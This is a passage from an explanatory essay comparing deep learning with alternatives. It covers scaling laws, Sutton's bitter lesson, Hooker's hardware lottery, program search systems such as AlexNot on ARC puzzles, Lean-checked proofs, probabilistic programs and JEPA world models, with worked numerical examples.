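SuperVision was a deep network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Even without the extra pictures, it made about 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, ISI's entry. ISI combined several classifiers that used measurements designed by people, for example to describe edges and textures, while SuperVision learned its own measurements from the pixels.

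The contest showed that a network could learn better visual measurements than experts had designed. It didn't test learning against handwritten rules, because both teams trained their systems on labelled pictures. Krizhevsky and his colleagues gave some of the credit to the size of the new dataset and to graphics chips, which had become fast enough to train a large network. They trained theirs in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

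### What ten times the parameters buys

One contest couldn't show whether a larger network would be worth its cost, but scaling laws gave developers a way to estimate this in advance. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls them one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. As developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computing they use, its loss falls along a predictable curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

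L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on next-token prediction, averaged over many tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

N is the number of parameters (learned numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B scale the loss from a limited model and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

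Suppose the data stay fixed at one trillion tokens, so that B/D^β is always 0.179.

| Parameters | A/N^α | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.223 |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 2.031 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.943 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.192, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 10.8% to 13.1%. The second lowers it by only 0.088. Even unlimited parameters couldn't bring the loss below 1.869 without more data. Hoffmann and his colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large for their data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about as much computing.

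These constants depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit. Their corrected version raised E to 1.82, but it gives nearly the same benefit, 0.197, for the first tenfold increase in this example.

The formula made large investments easier to justify. A company could train small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Lenat had no such curve for Cyc. However, the curve did not predict what the larger model would be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

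### The faster fall since early 2026

Scaling laws of this kind imply diminishing returns, yet OpenAI's recent models have improved faster than its earlier ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability that a model gave the right token grew by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

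That ratio partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, some of the acceleration was catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

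Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the amount of computing used instead of dates. Without that, the data can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but the data do show that pretraining had not reached a ceiling. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

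Pretraining loss also misses a large part of recent progress because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models such as o3 arrived, although one of its four measures showed no change.

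### Sutton's bitter lesson

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the "much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had given a general argument for expecting simple methods to win.

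Sutton argues that as computing gets much cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, such as search and learning, keep improving and eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Researchers like to build in this knowledge because it helps within the length of a normal project. But he says the improvement levels off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to benefit from more computing. He concludes that researchers should build systems that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

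His evidence comes from the history of the field. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, trained neural networks replaced hand-designed measurements, as in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Cyc, which relied on hand-coded knowledge, also fits this pattern.

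The examples relied on human knowledge more than the argument suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, judged positions with thousands of features that its designers had chosen, some with help from grandmasters. The 2012 network was built on the assumption that a pattern useful in one part of a picture would be useful in another. This knowledge helped both systems without getting in the way of using more computing.

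Sutton's argument doesn't require neural networks, though people often cite it in support of them. Deep Blue had no neural network, and neither did the statistical systems that first won in speech recognition. A program that searched for other programs would fit his conclusion just as well if it kept improving with more computing.

### Hooker's hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep learning for vision by the end of the 1980s, but they had to wait decades for suitable chips. These were graphics chips, developed for video games, which require huge numbers of simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to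 train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later, another team could do the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

In the 1980s, the available software and hardware favoured symbolic AI over neural networks. The popular programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, were made for manipulating symbols, and companies built special computers to run LISP.

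The sparse language models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are a more recent example, because they need extra computing power partly due to how graphics chips work. Readable models like these might need less of it on different chips.

Sutton and Hooker can both explain deep learning's success in 2012, when a general learning method ran on hardware that suited it. Their predictions differ for a method that makes good use of extra computing but runs badly on graphics chips. If Sutton is right, cheaper computing should eventually make that disadvantage unimportant. If Hooker is right, the method could fall further behind, because chip designers keep optimising for the dominant method and few people can afford to build chips for an unproven alternative. Hooker would also expect a change of hardware to change which methods look best, while Sutton's argument gives no special role to the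 kind of chip. Nobody has tested these predictions by giving a promising alternative its own chips and several years of engineering.

### The record by December 2026

Deep learning has gone much further than most of its critics expected. In mathematics, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, and Sophie Huiberts, in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (2026), calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization. In software, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (2026) how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving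 rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Scores on difficult tests have risen just as quickly. The FrontierMath figures below come from a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and the rest come from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments.

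| Test | Earlier score | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics, since revised) | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3%, or 100% with a setup adapted to the model |

Several confident predictions that deep learning would reach a limit have failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, before nearly all the achievements described above. In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. This matched OpenAI's losses at the time, but was no longer true in 2026.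 *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata* said in 2025 that the field was using a lot of resources for "marginally better results", which is hard to reconcile with the results in the table.

Doubts about reliability have held up better. Lenat and Marcus called language models untrustworthy, unstable and brittle after ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. That example is out of date, but models are still inconsistent. In "Humanity's First Exam" (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

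### What success can prove

Deep learning can reach advanced AI, if that means matching the best current systems, because it produced them. Its record is weaker evidence on whether any other approach could do the same.

Alternatives to deep learning have had far less money. Cyc spent $200 million over about forty years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so Cyc's entire budget would have paid for fewer than two such runs. Funding has gone to the approaches that succeeded, which widens the gap.

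But funding alone can't explain why deep learning displaced other approaches. In the 1980s, governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems while neural networks were out of fashion, yet expert systems never became generally intelligent. The network that won in 2012 needed only two consumer graphics cards. Hooker could reply that gamers had already paid for decades of chip development, but researchers using other approaches could buy the same cards.

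A lack of computing power doesn't explain Cyc's failure well either. Faster computers would have helped its reasoners, but people would still have had to write its rules and find the exceptions. Automatic program search, by contrast, can cover more candidate programs with more computing power. This matters because the number of candidates grows enormously with program length. The failure of handwritten knowledge is therefore weak evidence about how far automatic search could go.

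Many of the systems behind deep learning's successes are not purely neural. Language models now write and run ordinary programs, and some of their mathematical results depend on proof checkers that follow explicit logical rules. The success of these systems shows that a neural network can be the most important part of an advanced system, but not that it has to be the only part.

Supporters of an alternative could show that it is worth taking seriously without matching GPT-4's budget. They could measure its performance at several small sizes and check whether it improves as steadily as a network does. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly fitted their formula to runs that were mostly much smaller than the model they went on to build. Steep improvement would give investors a reason to pay for a larger test, while an early plateau would be evidence that networks are hard to replace.

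## Program search and hybrids as alternatives

Program synthesis means searching automatically for a program that fits given examples. It is the strongest form of AI without neural networks, because it produces explicit code and, unlike Cyc, doesn't need people to write each rule.

### Choosing the shortest explanation

Endlessly many programs fit any set of examples, including one that simply lists them, so the search needs a way to choose. A common criterion, minimum description length, favours the program that minimises

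length(program) + length(data given the program)

with both lengths in bits. The second term is whatever someone who already had the program would still need in order to rebuild the data exactly.

Suppose a list of the even numbers from 2 to 200 has three wrong entries. Writing out all hundred numbers at 8 bits each takes 800 bits. If a rule that counts up in twos takes 40 bits, and each exception takes 15 (7 for its place in the list and 8 for its value), the rule and its three exceptions take 40 + 45 = 85 bits. With 50 exceptions, the total would be 790 bits, still slightly less than the full list. With 51, it would be 805, and the criterion would favour writing out the list, which amounts to concluding that there is no useful pattern.

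Description length can also be used to measure probability. If every extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. These lengths depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in instruction for "even" makes rules about even numbers short, and therefore likely, before the search uses any data. By choosing the language, designers can put a lot of knowledge into a search without writing a rule for any particular problem.

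### Why the search explodes

The simplest search tries every program with one instruction, then every program with two, and so on. It runs each program on the examples and keeps the one with the shortest total description. If the language has 50 instructions and the computer tests a million programs a second, the time grows like this:

| Instructions in the program | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
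|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 16 billion | 4 hours |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 98 quadrillion | 3,100 years |

With blind search, ten times as much computing extends the longest program that can be found by only about 0.6 of an instruction. The research review *ARC-AGI 2025* calls this basic design "horribly inefficient". Sutton argues for methods that make good use of extra computing, which blind search does not do.

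If guidance could narrow the 50 choices at each step to the 5 most promising, there would be only about 10 million ten-instruction programs, and the computer could test them in ten seconds. People can write hints to guide the search, or a neural network can predict which instructions are likely. A library of useful routines also helps, because it turns a long program into a few steps. An evolutionary search uses earlier attempts as guidance. It keeps the programs whose output came closest to the target, makes random changes to them and tests the results. Closeness can be misleading, though, because a program with one wrong step may produce output that looks nothing like the target.

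### How far AlexNot gets without a network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (December 2026), Case and Danger tested how far a guided search could go without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, solves the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can program the answers in advance, but all the rules use concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness.

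Case and Danger gave AlexNot pattern-matchers for concepts of this kind. The pattern-matchers guide an evolutionary search for programs. AlexNot scores each program by adding its errors to its complexity, as in the criterion above. It keeps many candidate programs and returns a range of answers with estimated probabilities, and a person can read every step of its reasoning.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.000035. Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three in the 2025 ARC contest, at less than a 5,000th of the cost. The comparison is generous, since the 2025 winner scored 24.03%. The contest also used hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones and adapt a program to them, even unintentionally.

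Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. They conclude that the two systems do better together than either does alone, which is only possible if they solve partly different puzzles. NVARC's winning score was 7.5 percentage points lower, but it came from the contest's private puzzles, so the difference may not measure exactly what AlexNot added.

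A second version, AlexNot-ODE, looks for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. For example, a cup of coffee cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room. From a few noisy temperature readings, a search could find that equation or a longer one that fits every wobble, but it would penalize the longer one for its extra terms. Case and Danger report that AlexNot-ODE rediscovered real equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data. People had already developed a notation in which these equations are short. A field where nobody knows which quantities matter would be a harder test.

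Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, which they say fails outside its narrow domain. For interactive games and open-ended innovation, they offer only design sketches, and they call their one anecdote of open-ended invention "cherry-picked".

### AlexNot beside GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Other neural systems have overtaken the 2025 contest results too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the new winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85%. The test sets differ, but no plausible difference between them would close the gap of more than 80 points between AlexNot and Astra.

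AlexNot is cheaper to run than Astra. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra's output costs $40 per million tokens. Running AlexNot on one puzzle costs less than one of those tokens. AlexNot fails on most puzzles, but even its cost per solved puzzle, about $0.00026, would buy only six or seven tokens.

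Both systems rely on knowledge from people. The designers of AlexNot's pattern-matchers supplied its knowledge, while Astra's comes from training on an enormous amount of text and code, which may include public ARC puzzles and discussions of how to solve them. Astra's knowledge is also useful for writing software and proving theorems, whereas AlexNot needed a separate version to handle equations.

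Results on ARC puzzles may also overstate how capable program search is in general. In *Setting your own homework*, Lampinen (2026) warns that researchers can choose experiments that implicitly favour their preferred theory, and his main example is symbolic accounts of human thinking. He is writing about cognitive science, but the warning also applies to ARC because every ARC puzzle, unlike most everyday tasks, has an exact rule built from a few basic concepts.

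### Language models that write programs

A language model can supply the guidance that blind search lacks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. For each puzzle, several agents separately write and test programs. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public Kaggle leaderboard, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices, so the language model's guidance may not explain the whole lead over AlexNot.

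A person can read the winning program and run it on new grids, but the computations that led the model to generate it and the refiner to change an answer remain hidden in their weights.

A program can fit every example and still be wrong. Suppose a red square moves two cells to the right in every example and ends up against the wall. The rules "move two cells" and "move to the wall" both fit, but they give different answers on a wider grid. Someone who can read the program can at least see which rule it uses.

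The program can be written in English instead of computer code. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman used a language model to evolve Python programs as candidate solutions. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced Python with English. A model first writes 30 candidate instructions. If none of them works, it revises the best five one at a time, and if that fails, it looks at the best five together and writes five more. English can express ideas that are awkward to code, such as "complete the broken shape". But an English instruction can't run without a network to interpret it, so a reader may understand the instruction and still not know why the network applied it as it did.

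In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that deep learning was not enough to beat the contest and needed program synthesis as well. They later founded a company, Ndea, to pursue the combination. Whether Astra's 95.8% refutes them depends on whether a model's written reasoning counts as program synthesis or just deep learning. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account of OpenAI's earlier model o3 as a "deep learning-guided program search", in which the written reasoning is the program. More benchmark scores won't settle this disagreement over definitions. For anyone who wants to inspect the system, it matters more that Python code runs without the network and written reasoning doesn't.

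### Writing down how a game works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without stated rules or goals. To play well, a system needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A symbolic world model makes those predictions with explicit rules or code.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues built Schema, a system that makes a language model write such code (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, tests it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan the next moves. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

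OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema, using the same weights. The Schema figure comes from its developers, who reran at a higher setting any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. This raised the total by an unknown amount. Even so, the gap suggests the model could do far more when it had to write its hypotheses as code and test them.

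A later model, GPT-6 Astra, needed less help in ARC Prize's own testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on non-public games, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard setup that let the model carry its own notes forward. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's observation that the model used these notes to build a compact symbolic description of each game, including the lengths of its mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus, who has campaigned for such hybrids for nearly a decade, felt vindicated, but he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

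Astra's notes are a weaker guide to its behaviour than Schema's code is to Schema's. A network reads the notes and selects an action, but nothing ensures that the action matches them. Anyone can run Schema's code and compare its predictions with the game, although the network still determines what counts as an object.

Other groups want agents to learn symbolic world models in more general settings. The start-up NeoCognition is one company interested in this. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* proposes a method that builds and repairs causal rules while the agent acts. The method can also invent concepts. For example, a system that had learned separately that crates, barrels and carts move when pushed could create a category for all three and replace the three rules with one. People could read that rule but would have to work out for themselves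 what the new category meant.

### A network proposes and a checker verifies

Mathematics offers a much better check than a few examples. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The network that writes the proofs can therefore be useful even if it is very unreliable. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof, and the kernel will identify it.

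In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the proof's 17 million lines and the Lean community certified it within a day. Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

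Mathematicians can inspect the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses, the kernel and any single step of the proof. They can't see how Claude found the proof, but they don't need to know this to trust the result. The remaining risk is that someone translates the original question into Lean incorrectly and the kernel certifies a proof of the wrong statement. Experts can rule this out for a famous conjecture, but it is much harder to state exactly what it means for a hospital's software to be safe.

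Hybrids can also keep the network out of everyday decisions without a formal proof. Suppose a language model writes a program that calculates which households qualify for a benefit, and the benefits office runs the program without the model. Officials can test the program, and if it is short enough to read, a claimant's lawyer can object to a particular line. Why the model wrote that line is still unknown, but the model has no further influence on who gets the money. This approach fails when a decision depends on interpretation, such as whether a letter describes genuine hardship, because the office would need the network again.

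### Keeping knowledge outside the network

Rules that are either true or false don't handle uncertainty well. A probabilistic program instead describes how the data could have arisen, including the random events. Software then works backwards from the data to the likely causes.

Suppose one machine in ten is faulty. A faulty machine always gives high readings, and a working one gives them half the time. After five high readings in a row, the two explanations have these weights:

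faulty: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

working: 0.9 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.028

The probability of a fault is 0.1 / 0.128, or 78%. Every assumption is visible, so an engineer who thinks only one machine in fifty is faulty can change the assumed fault rate and get 40%. But 30 possible causes, each present or absent, already allow more than a billion combinations, so software has to approximate. A neural network can suggest which combinations to examine, and a language model can write the program. People can still inspect the assumptions and the arithmetic, but not the reasons for the network's suggestions.

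Metis Reasoning, a London company that launched in October 2026, wants to keep this kind of explicit record for reasoning in general. Its co-founder Thore Graepel helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that would record its knowledge and how certain it is, with a separate part that would accept a new claim only if the evidence supported it. The system would choose each step by how much it reduced uncertainty. For example, two equally likely diagnoses amount to one bit of uncertainty. A test right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits on average, and one right 60% of the time leaves 0.97, so the system would choose the more accurate test if they cost the same.

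The founders' main evidence is a famous move by AlphaGo. The network that proposed moves had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human expert would play it, and the founders argue that AlphaGo found it through search and evaluation. But a game of Go has exact rules and ends with a winner, so AlphaGo could learn from the results of games against itself. Medicine doesn't have such exact rules or clear results. AlphaGo also used a neural network to evaluate positions, so explicit search didn't make those evaluations interpretable.

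*AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Metis will still use neural networks to interpret language and images. Graepel says a prototype can reason about scientific problems at PhD level, and he expects outsiders to be able to test a more robust version within three to six months. Metis had published no independent benchmarks when it launched. Graepel also claims that more scaling will never produce a trustworthy record of a model's reasoning. Language models' high scores don't refute this claim, because it is about whether people can audit the reasoning.

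If the system works as planned, users could read, correct and restrict access to its stored knowledge. But they couldn't see why the network that processed a scan or a research paper recorded one thing instead of another, and a mistaken entry could look as orderly as a correct one.

### Tasks that nothing can check

A search has some way to tell good attempts from bad ones when the task is a Lean proof, an ARC puzzle or a game of Go. It has no such built-in test for a letter to a bereaved family or a city's transport policy. Designers can ask a person or another model to judge those attempts, but these judges make mistakes.

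Suppose, as in the Lean example, that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that a judge accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that percentage. If half of the attempts were right, 99% of the accepted answers would be right. Without an exact checker, a hybrid therefore depends heavily on how good the network's proposals are, and the network is the part people can't inspect.

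The evidence for program search and hybrids comes almost entirely from tasks with exact answers. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where software can verify the result, and to have many problems with open-ended work. AlexNot can't hold a conversation or take on an unfamiliar job, so it falls well short of advanced AI as defined here. The hybrids that come closer all use a neural network to choose what to try.

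Designers can still check parts of an open-ended task. For a patient with several illnesses, a hybrid system could look up drug interactions in an explicit database and prove that no dose exceeds its limit, and a doctor could read both checks. The network would still suggest which illness to treat first.

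## World models and other neural designs

Many of the best-funded alternatives to today's language models are themselves neural networks. Some change the training goal, for example by having a network predict what a robot's camera will see next instead of the next word. Others keep next-word prediction but replace the transformer. A few change the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the weights. If one of these designs overtook language models, the leading systems would still be neural networks, and whether people could interpret them would depend on the design.

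### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), wants to build AI around world models. He defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Companies use the term for quite different things. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates images and 3D scenes, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI.

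LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess where every leaf on a tree behind the robot will be, although the leaves don't affect the task. JEPA predicts an abstract description of the scene, which can leave them out. Suppose a robot arm slides along a track in front of a tree. Training uses recordings of the arm and repeats four steps:

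1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, its encoding. Ideally this records that the arm is at position 2 and ignores the leaves.
2. A predictor network takes the encoding and an action, such as "move right by 1", and predicts the next encoding, which should put the arm at 3.
3. The encoder turns the image that actually came next into an encoding.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the predicted encoding and the actual one.

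These steps have a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the encoding 0 and the predictor always predicts 0, the error is zero and the networks have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. According to *MA-JEPA* (2026), designers prevent it either by treating the two sides of the comparison differently, for instance by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or by adding a penalty. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) takes the second route:

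loss = (squared difference between predicted and actual encodings) + λ × (penalty)

The penalty is large unless the encodings of different images spread out in all directions, roughly like a bell curve. Encodings that are all 0 therefore get a large penalty, because they don't spread out at all.

To use the trained networks, someone supplies a picture of the desired result, say the arm at position 5. The system encodes the picture, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted encoding ends up closest to the goal's. From position 2, three moves to the right would reach the goal. The robot makes the first move, takes a new picture and plans again. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier system, V-JEPA 2, needed about 16 seconds to plan each action this way, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated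 pixels.

### Two out of three grasps

Meta has continued this work since LeCun left. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) describes transformer predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The researchers used an encoder that Meta had already trained and kept it fixed, so the encodings couldn't collapse.

They tested the models on a real robot arm, alongside two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

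| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. A picture of the finished task specifies the goal more exactly than a sentence does, and someone has to arrange the scene to take the picture. They also suspect that the π models failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" was rare in the robot data used to adapt them. RoboJEPA still failed in almost three-quarters of its attempts at the hardest task, far from the reliability a household robot would need.

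The evidence on scaling is more encouraging. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters. It predicted the errors of the two larger models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.0014. The curve was close to its minimum error, so more computing alone would have helped little. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, on sharper images, lowered that minimum. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

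### What people can read in a JEPA

Engineers can see which plans a JEPA planner considered and how close each one's predicted result came to the goal. But the numbers in its encodings have no predefined meaning, and *From Generation to Simulation* lists this opacity among the design's drawbacks. *LeWAM* (2026) reports that a related design learned representations relevant to control, but this does not establish what each representation stands for.

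Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn predicted encodings into video. The videos show that larger models track objects and contact with the gripper better. But this network has to fill in three frames for every one that the encodings describe, so a convincing video can contain details that the world model never predicted.

LeCun expects the design to make AI easier to control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But the design guarantees only that the system chooses actions whose predicted encoding is close to the goal's encoding, and both encodings come from a trained network. If the encoding omits a wine glass beside a robot arm, a plan that breaks the glass scores as well as one that avoids it.

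### LeCun's case against language models

In a July 2026 talk reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun said that language models are useful but would not lead to real intelligence. He argued that they handle sequences of symbols well, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The comparison depends on how one counts. If a child's eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second for the 16,000 hours the child is awake before age four, the total is about 115 trillion bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of four bytes each receives 120 trillion. Much of the visual data is repetitive because a scene changes little from moment to moment, but text contains little information about how things move or what happens when someone pushes them.

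The strongest reply to LeCun is what language models have done since he first made this argument. He had said no model trained on text would ever learn to answer a question about objects on a moving table, but GPT-4 could answer it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require a player to discover what each action does. LeCun could respond that recent models also learn from images and from trial and error, so their success doesn't show that text is enough. But he would then be conceding that companies can extend language models instead of replacing them.

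His argument is more persuasive for robots. ABC News quotes Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, which involves geometry, motion and contact. But in robot tests, π0.5, which is built on a model trained with images and text, did about twice as well as RoboJEPA at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. RoboJEPA was far better at grasping and lifting, so the tests don't show which approach is better.

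### A billion dollars and few results

AMI Labs closed a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026. Metavert's later comparison, *World Labs vs Ami Labs*, describes the company as research-first and says it had not yet shipped a product. VentureBeat reports that AMI has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla, but this is a plan to use the technology, not evidence that it works. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle. RoboJEPA, which Zholus and colleagues call the largest JEPA predictor so far, belongs to Meta rather than AMI.

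In September, World Labs announced a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video while the user controls the camera, and that rebuilds real scenes in 3D from a few pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says the model beats specialised models at 3D reconstruction. People can inspect the scenes it produces, which they can't do with a JEPA encoding, but the model is a large transformer and its computations are no easier to follow. A convincing scene also doesn't show that the model can predict the effects of a robot's actions.

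### A fixed-size memory

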